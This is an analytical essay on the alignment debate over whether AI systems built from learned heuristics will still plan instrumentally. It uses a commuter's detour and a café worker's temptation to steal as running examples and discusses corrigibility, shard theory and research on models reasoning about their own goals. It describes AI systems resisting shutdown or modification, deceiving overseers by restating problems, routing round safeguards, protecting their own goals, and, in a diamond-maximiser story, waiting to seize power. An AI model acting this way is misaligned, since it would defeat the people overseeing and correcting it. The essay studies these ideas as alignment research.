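# Human planning over habit as a model for reasoning in AI systems

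## Habit, planning and the argument about AI

People do much of what they do out of habit, without working out where it will lead. They take their usual road to work and lock the door behind them without thinking. They can also stop and plan a new way to get something they want. Psychologists have studied habit and planning, and how they mix, since the nineteenth century.

The distinction between habit and planning has since become part of a dispute about artificial intelligence. Training gives an AI system many quick, learned responses. Some people find this reassuring, because a collection of responses does not seem like something that would scheme. Their opponents in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, reply that humans also rely on learned responses and still plan.

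### The basic terms

A commuter who has driven home over the same bridge for ten years reads one morning that the city has closed it for repairs.

A heuristic is a quick, learned response or rule of thumb that someone applies without working out its consequences. "Stay off the ring road after five" is a heuristic, and so is following the car in front when the signs are confusing. The word applies whether the response is stored in a brain or in the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

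Researchers define habit more narrowly in experimental work, as a response that a situation triggers and that persists when the person no longer wants its outcome. The commuter acts from habit in this sense if she turns towards the bridge at the usual lights although she knows about the repairs. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) begins with a similar case, in which a professor walks up to an entrance he has used for years despite knowing that it is shut. Frequency alone is a poor test of habit, since people also repeat actions that they still have good reason to take.

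Planning means choosing an action by first working out where it and its alternatives would lead. For example, a commuter is planning when she pictures the map, rules out the bridge and compares the tunnel with the ferry.

Reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward, gives the contrast a mathematical form. A model-free chooser keeps a stored value for each action and corrects it a little after every outcome. In the simplest version the rule is:

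new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the turn towards the bridge has a stored value of 10, the turn towards the tunnel has a value of 6, α is 0.1, and a closed bridge yields a reward of 0. Over five wasted trips, the bridge's value drops to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and then 5.9. A commuter who always chose the turn with the higher stored value would drive to the closed bridge five evenings in a row and try the tunnel on the sixth.

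A model-based chooser instead keeps a model of the world (which road leads where, and how long each takes) and computes the values when she needs them by simulating the outcomes. The closure changes one entry in the model, so the tunnel has the higher value on the first evening. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, who also use the drive home as an example in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018), stress that simulation, though more flexible, takes more time and effort than looking up a stored number.

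Kool and colleagues treat model-free choice as the way the habit system works, but the match is loose. Model-free values still follow rewards, however slowly, whereas Wood and colleagues describe a habit as a direct link from situation to response. They present research that equates habit with model-free choice as one programme among several.

### One system, two systems or more

Many people know a similar contrast as System 1 and System 2, the dual-process labels for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the labels famous. They suggest a clean division between thinking that is fast, automatic and rigid and thinking that is slow, effortful and flexible.

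Psychologists dispute this because the features can occur separately. Wood and colleagues report that this is true even of the characteristics of habit. They also distinguish habit from automatic goal pursuit, which is fast and may be unconscious but can reach a goal by different means. For example, a hungry person with an unnoticed wish for comfort may end up with pizza, fried chicken or pie. A single action can also combine habit and planning. Kool and colleagues imagine a driver who checks the traffic report out of habit every evening and then uses it to plan a route.

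Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska go further and hold that goals drive all human action, including habits. On their account, the professor walks to the closed entrance because his old goal of using it is still stronger than his newer one. Wood and colleagues object that nobody could refute this, since a defender can always suggest another hidden goal after an experimenter rules one out. They conclude that habits and goals work through separate systems that interact. The objection seems fair, but the argument about AI depends only on the weaker claim that the same person sometimes works out consequences before responding and sometimes doesn't.

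### Why corrigibility might be unnatural

Alignment writers call planning "consequentialist reasoning", by which they mean selecting actions by their predicted results, not the ethical theory of consequentialism. A system shows this kind of reasoning when it reaches the same end from many different starting points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, gives the example of a blender in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander. A blender that blends apples well need not have any goal. But if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into the fridge for apples and blended those, and did so in several different houses, Yudkowsky would credit it with some consequentialism about blended apples. Opening the fridge would then be an instrumental goal, something sought because it helps to reach another goal.

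A corrigible AI willingly lets the people responsible for it correct it, change it or shut it down. The term dates from a 2014 paper by Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and two colleagues. *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of that work, defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite rational agents' default incentives to resist. According to alignment researcher Steven Byrnes in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), such an AI does not stop anyone from switching it off or tamper with its off switch. It repairs the switch if it breaks, but does not press it or persuade anyone else to. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, researcher Max Harms describes a corrigible AI more simply as one that treats itself as a tool and keeps the human in control.

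Yudkowsky and Soares think corrigibility conflicts with capable reasoning, and they call it "anti-natural". *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives two reasons. First, a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and keeps that goal, so a system that selects actions by their results has a reason to avoid both shutdown and modification. Second, solving hard problems takes persistence in finding ways round obstacles, and a developer's safeguard is another obstacle to completing the task. Harms, who writes online as Raelifin, calls a goal anti-natural when it requires a mind to learn habits of thought opposite to those that produce competence, which training for competence favours. *Simplifying Corrigibility* makes a narrower claim, that almost everything people want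 from a corrigible AI is natural enough and the difficulty is getting it not to resist modification.

### The objection from heuristics

Byrnes accepts the conflict only for a system whose preferences are all about future states of the world. People also care about what happens along the way, and he sees no reason why an AI could not. In his sketch, an AI scores each plan on how many paperclips it will yield and on how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control throughout, then picks a plan that does well on both. He admits that he does not know how to make an AI reliably learn the idea of humans remaining in control.

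A more common objection starts from the fact that nobody writes a goal into a network. Alex Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, says that reward "chisels circuits into the AI" and that it is a mistake to think of it as specifying a goal. Scott Alexander's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* predicts that a model trained on office work would have something like a drive to complete the work, together with many vague heuristics, reflexes and subgoals that point weakly in the same direction. Evolution did much the same to people. Soares observes in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* that evolution selected for reproduction but produced creatures with a "messier suite of goals", such as good meals and admiring friends, who later invented birth control. Shard theory, which treats learned values as influences active in some situations and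 not in others, builds on a similar view.

The objector says that if that is what training produces, the argument for incorrigibility is about a different kind of system. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar objection in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that pessimists assume a model will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", while his company's researchers find that models are psychologically far more complex.

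In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes with approval Yudkowsky's answer that the number of goals makes no difference. A superintelligence with the goals of making paperclips and staples would pursue a weighted sum of the two exactly as it would have pursued paperclips alone. This answers the "single" part of Amodei's complaint but not the harder part. If a system has a hundred responses, each triggered by its own situation, rather than a hundred goals, the responses may not add up to anything the system pursues.

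### The reply from human planning

The reply to that harder part is that human beings have the messy structure and plan anyway. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, provides most of the material for this argument in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of his report on scheming AIs. The argument has five steps.

1. Much human conduct comes from learned heuristics. Carlsmith's examples include the hand that is in the cookie jar before its owner has decided anything, the trader who relies on gut feeling, and the person who goes by "honesty is the best policy" without calculating when honesty pays. Heuristics like these are often the better tool. A bond trader with good instincts will tend to beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts would misfire in another market.

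2. People still reach goals by routes that no heuristic contains. Describe an arbitrary task to someone who has never done it, Carlsmith writes, and they can reason out how to do it, often decently at the first attempt. He credits people with a "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine". The commuter who leaves her car at the office, takes the ferry and borrows her sister's bicycle on the far side may know how to do each of these things by heart. Nothing she has learned joins them into a way home.

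3. Some of these routes go round rules and institutions. The commuter might notice that the barrier on the bridge stops cars but leaves a gap for a pedestrian, or that the guard waves through anyone in a work vest. She has learned to obey road signs, and on most evenings she obeys them without reflection. Once she is looking for a way across, the closure can enter her reasoning as a fact about the route, with a certain chance of a fine attached. Carlsmith mentions the same pattern as a standard worry about AI in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, under the name "nearest unblocked strategy": a system respects the letter of every restriction it cares about and takes the closest route that none of them blocks.

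4. A reasoning model also deliberates on top of heuristics. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out a chain of thought before it answers or acts. Its weights hold the learned responses. In the chain of thought it can list options, predict what each would lead to and drop the bad ones, which is planning by the definition above. Yudkowsky judged GPT-2, an early language model without such training, far less consequentialist than a human being. Developers have strong reasons to push models the other way, because hard research calls for persistence past one roadblock after another, as *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* extends the parallel to ends as well as means, on the assumption that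 agents built from language models, like people, make decisions about their goals and that those decisions matter.

5. So heuristics in the weights do not by themselves rule out instrumental reasoning. Carlsmith draws this conclusion for messy minds in general. Messiness, he says, is "quite compatible" with worries about power-seeking, and his evidence is humanity.

Steps 1 to 3 give a counterexample to the inference from "this mind runs on heuristics" to "this mind will not reason its way round a safeguard". People do both, so anyone who draws the inference has to explain why it fails for them. One kind of creature that does both is enough for a counterexample, however much it relies on each. Step 4, which makes the counterexample relevant to language models, is easier to challenge. The written steps in a chain of thought may not steer the model's conduct as a commuter's planning steers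 hers, even though they look like deliberation.

The conclusion removes one ground for confidence that a model will not reason instrumentally, but it does not predict that a model will. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* calls consequentialist planning a bedrock assumption of the familiar takeover stories and finds the arguments for it unconvincing. A reader could agree with that and still accept all five steps. Carlsmith himself suspects that alignment writers may have relied too heavily on the image of a perfect maximiser. Mowshowitz goes further than the conclusion does. He expects the psychological complexity of present models to fall away as they become more capable, leaving systems that in effect act optimally. The human case cannot support that claim, since people have kept their heuristics, so it needs a separate argument.

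The five steps also don't establish how often such reasoning would occur. People spend much of their lives acting largely out of habit. Kool and colleagues propose that the brain plans only when the expected extra reward justifies the effort, and a model whose training mostly rewarded familiar answers might likewise seldom need to plan. Scheming, in which a model behaves well only as a strategy for gaining power later, would also require the good behaviour to depend on the model's calculation that it would help, and to stop if that calculation changed. The heuristics behind the behaviour therefore could not be fully fixed, which is why Carlsmith thinks that scheming may require a cleaner kind of goal-directedness than ordinary helpful work does.

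Whether instrumental reasoning leads to harm is a separate question. The commuter reasons this way when she considers the ferry and the bicycle, and nearly everything people hope to get from a capable assistant is the same kind of reasoning. Even the gap in the barrier is only a possibility she has noticed. She may see that it would get her home and still take the tunnel, because she does not want to be someone who walks onto a closed bridge.

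## The view that reasoning escapes learned dispositions

The commuter turns back from the closed bridge because she has learned to value or avoid something. Some alignment writers expect such learned dispositions to stop governing what an AI does if it reasons well enough. The AI might find methods its dispositions do not cover, or reconsider the goals those dispositions serve.

### Yudkowsky's test

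In his conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky explains that the blender that fetches its own apples passes his test because it would be very unlikely to keep ending up with blended apples if nothing in it were choosing among paths. Variety in the means matters as much as variety in the starting points. A thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees from any temperature, but it uses one fixed rule. The blender has to fetch apples in a different kitchen each time, and no set of blending reflexes would be enough for that.

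Yudkowsky also considers how much of the world a system reasons about. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches ahead through possible moves, and he thinks programs of this type are more consequentialist than people usually are. But AlphaGo searches only over board positions. A more worrying Go player, in his view, would lose some games on purpose so that people kept playing, or copy itself to other computers to get more games, without having been trained to. GPT-2, by contrast, was trained on text about almost everything, but Yudkowsky doubts that it compared possible paths to see which led to an outcome it preferred. The argument about AI concerns a system that combines AlphaGo's search with a language model's breadth.

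In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised the difficulty that people often act from honour, or from an instinct not to kill, without seeing either as a means to an end. Yudkowsky replied that this shows only how poorly people understand the consequentialist structure of their own minds. An observer can often see what a sense of honour helps someone achieve, even when the person cannot. Ngo answered that evolution built this structure for an older environment, so people can pursue ends in a new one only if they reflect on those ends or if the two environments are alike. Yudkowsky disagreed, because he thinks the pattern that makes human behaviour coherent is simple and that simple patterns carry over to very different situations. He did not count the instinct not to kill among these patterns.

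Yudkowsky's reply makes his notion of consequentialism broader than planning. If honour counts as consequentialist because of the results it tends to produce, a habit can count too, even though people acting on habit don't work out the results. Only someone who works out where an action leads can discover that one of her own dispositions is getting in the way of her goals, so the argument that reasoning escapes learned dispositions has to be about planning.

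### Harmless skills in new combinations

Nate Soares makes the argument about means in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), a response to researchers at large AI companies who had suggested to him that they could simply train an AI not to deceive. Soares supposes that the training works, so that the AI avoids deceptive thoughts as well as deceptive statements, and argues that it could still end up deceiving people.

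He starts from the premise that whether deception would help with a task is a fact about the world. Removing an AI's inclination to deceive does not change that fact, and a capable AI is good at finding and using helpful facts of every kind. It does so with general thinking skills that are not themselves deceptive, such as simplifying a problem, looking at it from another angle, or restating it in abstract terms and solving that version. But the AI's trained aversion to deception responds to thoughts that resemble the ones developers trained against, and a restated problem may not resemble them. The AI can then arrive at a plan that works by deceiving someone without any step triggering the aversion.

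Something similar can happen to a scrupulous person. A shopkeeper who would never tell a lie tries five wordings of an advertisement and keeps the one that sells best. It sells best because customers misread it, but she chose it by comparing sales and never had a thought that felt like lying.

Soares does not think more training of the same kind would solve this. An AI can learn to avoid openly deceptive thoughts and still do its work, but it would be useless for hard problems if it also avoided combining its skills in new ways. Developers may not see the problem coming, because the AI develops these skills gradually on tasks unrelated to deception and can then suddenly start using them to deceive. Good behaviour in a less capable AI is therefore weak evidence that a more capable one will behave well. Soares adds that an AI with a general skill for diagnosing its own failures may notice that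 its thinking keeps breaking off on certain topics and start to investigate why.

He names two conditions under which the problem would not arise:

- Deception would not in fact serve any of the AI's goals. The AI could then consider deceiving its operators as hard as it liked and would correctly conclude that it should not. The shopkeeper would be in this position if every customer who misread the advertisement returned the goods and never came back.
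- The AI never combines its skills in a way that leads it to notice and exploit the advantage of deception. Soares takes this to be what most people hope for when they expect honesty training to work. He does not call it impossible, but he thinks developers would need to understand in detail which skills the AI has and how it is combining them. They might have to approve the subjects it thinks about, and have people review every new combination that sharply raised its expected chance of success.

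Soares illustrates this with a long story about an imaginary AI, a story he calls fanciful. Some may object that a real AI would not think that way. He replies that it must think in some way, and that any set of skills powerful enough for hard problems can combine in ways its makers did not intend. Mark Xu, then at the Alignment Research Center, questioned whether the easiest way past an aversion would be so elaborate, and Soares agreed that this was a fair question. Xu also said that most people who want honest AI hope to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, rather than only punish deception. Soares expects the same problem there, because an AI may understand its reasoning and not care about reporting it.

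A more serious objection is that Soares gives his AI the goal of finishing its task but only an aversion to certain thoughts. If the AI also had the goal of giving people a true picture of what it was doing, its general skills would serve that goal too. A shopkeeper who wants her customers to understand her will check how they might misread each wording, and will drop the one that sells best if she finds that it sells by misleading them. A defender of Soares can answer that finishing a task is a definite target, easy to recognise and reward, while honesty covers an open-ended range of situations, so training is more likely to produce a goal of finishing tasks and only an aversion to dishonesty. This may be right, but the argument about combining skills does not support this claim about training. Without the claim, the argument shows only that aversions are unreliable when they have no such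 goal behind them.

### A search that reinterprets its heuristics

Thane Ruthenis tries to explain how a mind made of heuristics would come to have general thinking skills at all, and what would then happen to the heuristics. *Value Formation* (2022) describes an agent with a model of the world, or world-model. The agent starts with heuristics and later acquires a general-purpose search:

heuristic: one part of the world-model → an action

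search: the whole world-model + a desired state → the actions that bring the world closest to that state

The heuristics come first because training improves the agent only in small steps, and each heuristic is a small improvement. Ruthenis supposes that together they get the agent perhaps half of the available reward. If the environment is too varied for fixed responses to do much better, training builds the search. The heuristics direct the search at first, because pointing it straight at the reward would bypass them and lose the know-how stored in them. In human terms, pain sets the problem to solve, fear keeps the mind away from certain plans, and a sudden threat makes someone jump back regardless of what she had planned.

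Control then gradually shifts, because an agent does better once it works out what its heuristics are for. Ruthenis gives the example of someone who becomes alert when she hears crunching sounds near her camp at night. As long as this is just a reflex, it helps her only when she hears the sounds. Once she realises that it protects her from ambush, she can avoid camping beside a noisy waterfall, watch for movement in the grass, and teach her child to do the same. She can also overrule the reflex in a forest she knows has no predators.

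Ruthenis expects the agent to repeat this at higher levels, merging several goals into a more general one that explains them, and calls the process "value compilation". The general goal replaces the ones it came from. A woman who recoils from murder concludes that she actually dislikes people dying, and could now kill a serial killer. A vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows decides that he valued them as signs of status, and would now gladly exchange them for yachts and champagne. Ruthenis fears that an AI that starts out caring about people might likewise decide that they were only one instance of something more abstract, and give them up for other instances of it.

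The result also depends on the order of events. Someone who enjoys looking at pictures of spiders and reading about their biology, but flees from real ones, may conclude that she likes spiders if she lives where there are few of them. If she had met them every day, she would have reached a more guarded view. A heuristic can also affect the process itself. Some people refuse to let more general aims replace their principles, and Ruthenis says this is how deontologists, who hold to moral rules whatever the consequences, come about.

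A defender of shard theory objected in the comments that nothing in the model explains why the heuristics should lose control. On the shard view, planning serves learned values, and a value that favours people would never support a plan in which they die, however the search reinterpreted that value. Ruthenis agreed, but replied that in an advanced agent the value itself would have less influence than the search's interpretation of it. The search could also use any gap in the value. If the value did not respond to lost thumbs, the search could satisfy both it and a cruel impulse by allowing people to lose their thumbs.

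In the same reply, Ruthenis conceded that heuristics would not merge into a single goal on their own. The pressure to merge comes from training, which favours agents that generalise well. The prediction therefore depends on how an AI is trained and for how long. The human examples give it mixed support, because the deontologist reasons as well as anyone and still keeps her rules.

### Reasoning about the goal itself

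Seth Herd, who worked in cognitive psychology and neuroscience before turning to alignment, applies the argument about ends to language models. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, he imagines a future agent built from a language model, with some long-term memory, good manners and no hidden agenda. A user has asked it to evaluate a product. After sorting the reviews, it asks itself why it sorted them, and concludes that it wanted to evaluate the product because the user asked. Normally it would stop there and hand over the results. But it could also ask why it does what users ask. It has no clear answer to that, because nobody explicitly gave it a final goal and its weights only imply one.

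Before this further step, the agent adopts whatever goal a user gives it. Herd describes the step as a shift from habitual, model-free thought to goal-directed, model-based thought, and notes that the same shift can change behaviour dramatically in people and animals.

Herd gives several reasons to expect that agents will reason about their top-level goals. Developers train models to reason about subgoals and about what users really mean, and no sharp line separates this from reasoning about top-level goals. Clarifying a goal can also help an agent achieve it. Herd concedes that abandoning a goal does not, since an agent sent to fetch coffee will not fetch it if it decides to do something else. But an agent can set out to understand its goal better and end up with a different one.

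Training on long tasks discourages models from changing goals halfway, but Herd thinks this pressure fades once they stop doing so during training. That would leave their resistance to changing goals barely strong enough for the situations that training covered. An agent with memory would also need to reach an unwelcome conclusion only once, because it could store the conclusion and act on it from then on.

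Reasoning might lead an AI to conclusions that differ from its past conduct because it can consider situations that never came up in training. Someone who is asked for five dollars may wonder what she will do the next hundred times. Few people consider how their values would apply if they ran the world, because few will ever be in that position. A very capable AI might have reason to consider this, and it would have to rely on dispositions it acquired while helping with spreadsheets and essays.

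Herd thinks the agent could reach good or bad conclusions about its goals. It might conclude that, so far as it has a goal, the goal is to follow instructions, or that it should be helpful, harmless and honest in the way its makers intended. It might decide that it has no ultimate goal and needs none. It might also fix a good goal in place and protect it from later change. When Herd led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 through a long conversation about its goals, the model brought up, largely unprompted, the idea of preventing such changes. But the agent might instead decide that being harmless means forcing people to be safe, or that it can supply its own goals without humans. Herd can think of more bad conclusions than good ones, but admits that counting them is a very inexact way to judge the odds.

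Many people expect a well-behaved model to choose good goals however long it thinks, just as a kind ten-year-old usually grows into a decent adult. Herd replies that the child has brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working as her opinions change. A language model has no such mechanisms, so its values are closer to habits of thought and don't separately influence its decisions. This reply assumes that human decency depends more on those mechanisms than on learning. Alexander raised the opposite possibility with Yudkowsky, using a story about a child who is punished over a cookie and never again tests the rule against stealing.

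A reader of Herd's essay made a different objection, that an agent can reason about a goal without being able to change it. People can ask whether they want thirst to control what they do, but they cannot decide to stop being thirsty. A hunger striker with strong reasons to refuse water still feels thirsty. Developers have used enormous computing power to train models to follow instructions, and the reader found it hard to imagine a model reasoning its way out of that training.

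The comparison works well against the idea that a model might simply drop the goal of following instructions, but less well against the idea that it might reinterpret that goal. There is little room to argue about what would satisfy thirst, whereas an agent can reasonably wonder what counts as following an instruction. The reader accepted that a model might learn a distorted version of the goal or find a creative way to misread it, and Herd's argument depends on those cases.

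### Early tests

Herd wrote in September 2025 that no experiment had directly examined what happens when a model reasons about its goals. The closest work Herd could find was *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024). It starts from the observation that long tasks require an agent to notice when a plan is failing and step back from it. An efficient agent would step back exactly when reconsidering some part of its plan would change what it does next. If such an agent had a goal that it would abandon on reflection, the same skill would lead it to examine and abandon that goal. The danger therefore requires both well-timed stepping back and preferences that the agent would abandon on reflection, and Lucassen and colleagues looked for each in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

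In a test of stepping back, the models were asked to solve quadratic equations by factoring and to change to the quadratic formula only if necessary. Their written reasoning was interrupted at regular intervals, and they were asked whether they should change their approach. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

The result is fragile. Different wordings of the question gave noticeably different answers, and Lucassen and colleagues had to pick one wording arbitrarily. They meant to use only equations that do not factor, but both worked examples in the paper factor. In one, a model correctly reduces 5x² − 50x + 125 to 5(x − 5)² and then switches to the quadratic formula anyway. Models may therefore have sometimes switched because the instructions mentioned a second method, rather than because they recognized that the first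 had failed. In a separate game, where the models had to learn which of three levers gave the best rewards, none came close to choosing that lever every time.

For the second ingredient, the researchers used the card game Dominion. They asked each model which card it preferred in every pair from a set of six, then looked for cycles, such as preferring card A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone with such preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original card. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers showed the models a cycle and asked whether to keep or remove it, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under all six wordings of the question, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

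Lucassen and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be more likely to abandon preferences that do not survive examination. They are less sure how to interpret GPT-4's more consistent preferences, which could mean that models are approaching a stable form of corrigibility or are on the way to losing it. Either conclusion is hard to draw from a card game. Cyclic preferences among cards are a mistake for a player who wants to win, so correcting them serves that goal, whereas Herd is concerned about a model that starts to question the goal itself.

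Later work has come closer to Herd's question. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models rewrote their own prompts over many rounds. Three values appeared across the models in the first rewritten version and remained stable, while later rounds added more situational ones such as adaptability and care. This gives no sign that repeated self-revision soon overturns a model's stated goals, but the experiment tracked what the models wrote about their values, which may differ from how they would act. GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary of values through more than a hundred rounds, but an independent judge could not tell its changes in those rounds apart, so its values may have stayed the same because it was hardly revising anything.

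There is also some evidence that models raise the subject without prompting. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers what kind of agent it wants to be and takes that into account when it acts. They noticed this in transcripts of ordinary evaluations that never mentioned training. In their examples, the model tried to preserve goals it seemed to think its developers shared. That resembles Herd's hopeful case, although Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals.

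A model that tries to examine its goals may be unable to detect them. Researchers have tried to measure this ability by inserting the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asking whether it detects anything. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated these experiments on many models, found the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors could explain much of what looks like introspection. If models cannot detect their own goals, Herd's agent would have to infer them from its past behaviour and from what people have written about AI. It could still reach a new conclusion about its goals, but that conclusion might have little connection to the dispositions that had guided it until then.

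## The view that learned values direct the planning

Ruthenis and Herd both describe minds that reason about their learned dispositions and revise them. In shard theory, the dispositions direct the reasoning. On this view, a person's learned values determine what she plans for, what she thinks about while planning and which plans she accepts, so becoming a better planner makes her better at getting what she values. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, published the theory in 2022 to explain how people come to have values. They think AI systems could acquire values in a similar way.

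### How a shard forms

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates her brain's reward system, and her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Learning researchers call this step credit assignment. Many such rewards form a friendship shard, which influences her decisions in similar situations.

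For Turner, a value is just an influence of this kind. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, he imagines a person's love of candy as a few thousand small rules, including these:

- If candy is in view, grab it.
- If hungry and low on sugar, and candy seems obtainable, make getting candy a subgoal for the planner.
- If someone mentions candy, and at least a little hungry, salivate.

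Grabbing and salivating are reflexes, but the rule about hunger starts planning. One value can therefore include both a heuristic and a plan. Turner adds that none of the rules has to be perfect. Someone who lost the salivating rule would still value candy, and two people with rather different rules can both value it.

It is uncertain how well this theory describes humans. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares it with psychology and neuroscience, and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning but that it leaves out top-down influences on learning. For example, a child who hears that stealing is wrong may apply the rule in a shop where nobody has ever rewarded or punished her. If much of human learning works like this, people's values are less tied to particular situations than the theory implies. Those values would then be more dependable, but reward would explain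 less about where they come from.

Turner and Pope say that shards "bid" for and against plans, meaning that an active shard makes a person more likely to adopt a plan if she expects it to lead to things the shard favours. Pope explained in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that values also influence which plans come to mind. Someone thinking about how to get her mother out of a burning building will think of the fire brigade, but not of an explosion that throws her mother's body clear, although that would also get her mother out. The same bias can distort predictions. If an experimenter punishes groups of beetles for growing too large, people's first guess is that the beetles will restrain their breeding for the good of the group, which is poor evolutionary biology.

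### An aversion to stealing, step by step

Suppose Marta owes £600 in rent by Friday. She closes up alone at a café, and the till holds £900. Years of scolding, guilt and praise have given her a strong aversion to stealing. This aversion can affect her planning at three points.

1. **What she considers.** Marta asks herself how to get £600. She thinks of extra shifts, her brother, her guitar, and asking the landlord for another week. The till is the nearest money, but it may never occur to her as an answer.

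2. **How she judges each option.** While counting the takings, she does think of the till. She pictures the rent paid, and she also pictures the owner finding the money gone. Her need for money favours the plan, while her aversion and her fear of being caught count against it. She decides to sell the guitar.

3. **Whether she goes through with it.** The guitar doesn't sell, and on Thursday night she decides to take the money after all. But opening the drawer is a new situation, and the aversion may be stronger with the notes in her hand than it was when she made the plan on the bus. She puts them back.

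Some invented numbers show how the judging could go wrong:

| Plan | Need for money | Fear of being caught | Aversion to stealing | Love of the guitar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the guitar | +6 | 0 | 0 | −4 | +2 |
| Steal from the till | +8 | −2 | −9 | 0 | −3 |
| Take "an advance on wages" from the till | +8 | −2 | −2 | 0 | +4 |

For Marta to steal, the idea has to occur to her, her other motives have to outweigh her aversion, and she has to keep going once she is standing at the till. A single mistake can satisfy all three conditions. If she thinks of the money as an advance, the idea occurs to her easily, it seems only slightly wrong, and taking the money from the open drawer doesn't feel like theft. Soares's point that a problem can be restated until it no longer triggers a trained aversion applies here.

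A shard theorist can answer that Marta's aversion consists of many small responses, and that replacing the word "steal" affects only some of them. She would still have to hide what she was doing, falsify the count and face the owner in the morning. This is a good answer if her upbringing attached the aversion to secrecy and betrayal as well as to the word, but a greater need could still outweigh the aversion. If Marta were about to lose her home and her need counted for +16, the total for stealing would be +5, and she would steal even though her aversion was working as it always had.

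### Using planning to protect a value

Marta can also act before the temptation arises, by asking a colleague to close up with her. Turner gives a darker example of a kind man who becomes abusive towards his wife whenever they stay at a particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself, then while he is elsewhere he will avoid the house and try to get rid of the trait. His good values only need to control him when he decides where to go.

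This is Turner's reply to a common worry about imperfect values. A planner that searches for the highest-scoring plan on a flawed measure tends to choose one that the measure overrates, even when the errors are random. This effect is known as the optimiser's curse. Suppose a planner compares several equally good plans, and its estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, it will overestimate the winning plan by about 0.85 if there are 3 plans, 2.5 if there are 100, and 3.2 if there are 1,000. The curse is mild with errors like these but becomes severe if the search includes plans with enormous errors, such as a plan that scores well because it fools the judge.

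Turner thinks ordinary planners mostly avoid the severe form. He might pass over a promising research direction because he was grumpy when he considered it, but he doesn't expect such a mistake to kill him. He imagines one child who cares about working hard and another who cares about getting his mother to judge that he is working hard. The second child has a reason to look for anything that would fool her. The first has no such reason, and if he can think about his own thinking, he will avoid trains of thought that would trick him into working less. Turner concludes that values "steer optimization" and are not what the optimisation works against.

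The difference is real, but Turner's own rough program for such a planner makes it look smaller. The program starts with a plan to do nothing and accepts a change whenever the agent's value predicts a better result. The agent still selects plans by a judgement that may be wrong, even if it never tries to exploit the errors. It can avoid only the errors it anticipates. Marta can arrange not to be alone with the till because she recognises the temptation to steal, but she would take no precautions against taking "an advance on wages" if she had never thought of it as theft. A stronger planner would be better at spotting such errors, but it would also consider more plans that contain them.

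### The diamond debate

Turner and Soares argued over how much this matters, using the example of an AI that values diamonds, which are easier to define than human values. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner describes how developers might train one. They start with a model that already has the concept of a diamond from pictures and text, reward it for approaching diamonds, and penalise it for approaching other objects put in their place. They then set it harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, with a diamond at the end of each. A diamond is present every time the model is rewarded, so the diamond shard grows more than any other.

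Eventually the AI understands its own training. It avoids changes that would make it care less about diamonds, because it predicts that they would lead to fewer diamonds. By then it also has shards for power, games, reward and human approval. Its shards sometimes conflict, as when the AI stops to look at a nearby diamond and misses the chance to acquire a hundred more. It therefore settles on a single set of goals that serves its strongest shards better than letting them conflict. Turner calls this a "values handshake".

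The AI kills everyone along the way. Turner accepts this because the story is only meant to show that a value can survive as an AI becomes more intelligent. The story also shows that shard theory leaves the argument from human planning largely intact. The AI realizes that stealing diamonds from people too early would be unwise, so it waits until it can take over. Its learned values, which include nothing like Marta's aversion, direct its planning throughout and give it strong reason to pursue power as an instrumental goal.

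Soares objected in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that the training would not produce a single value for diamonds. The AI would acquire many goals, based on things that had accompanied diamonds during training, such as glittering objects, stones cut in a certain style, or being near a diamond. Tasks hard enough to make it intelligent would also reward it for understanding the world and using its memory well. These goals would lead to much the same behaviour in a weak AI. A powerful one would look for the best way to satisfy them, and Soares expected it to fill the universe with something other than diamonds.

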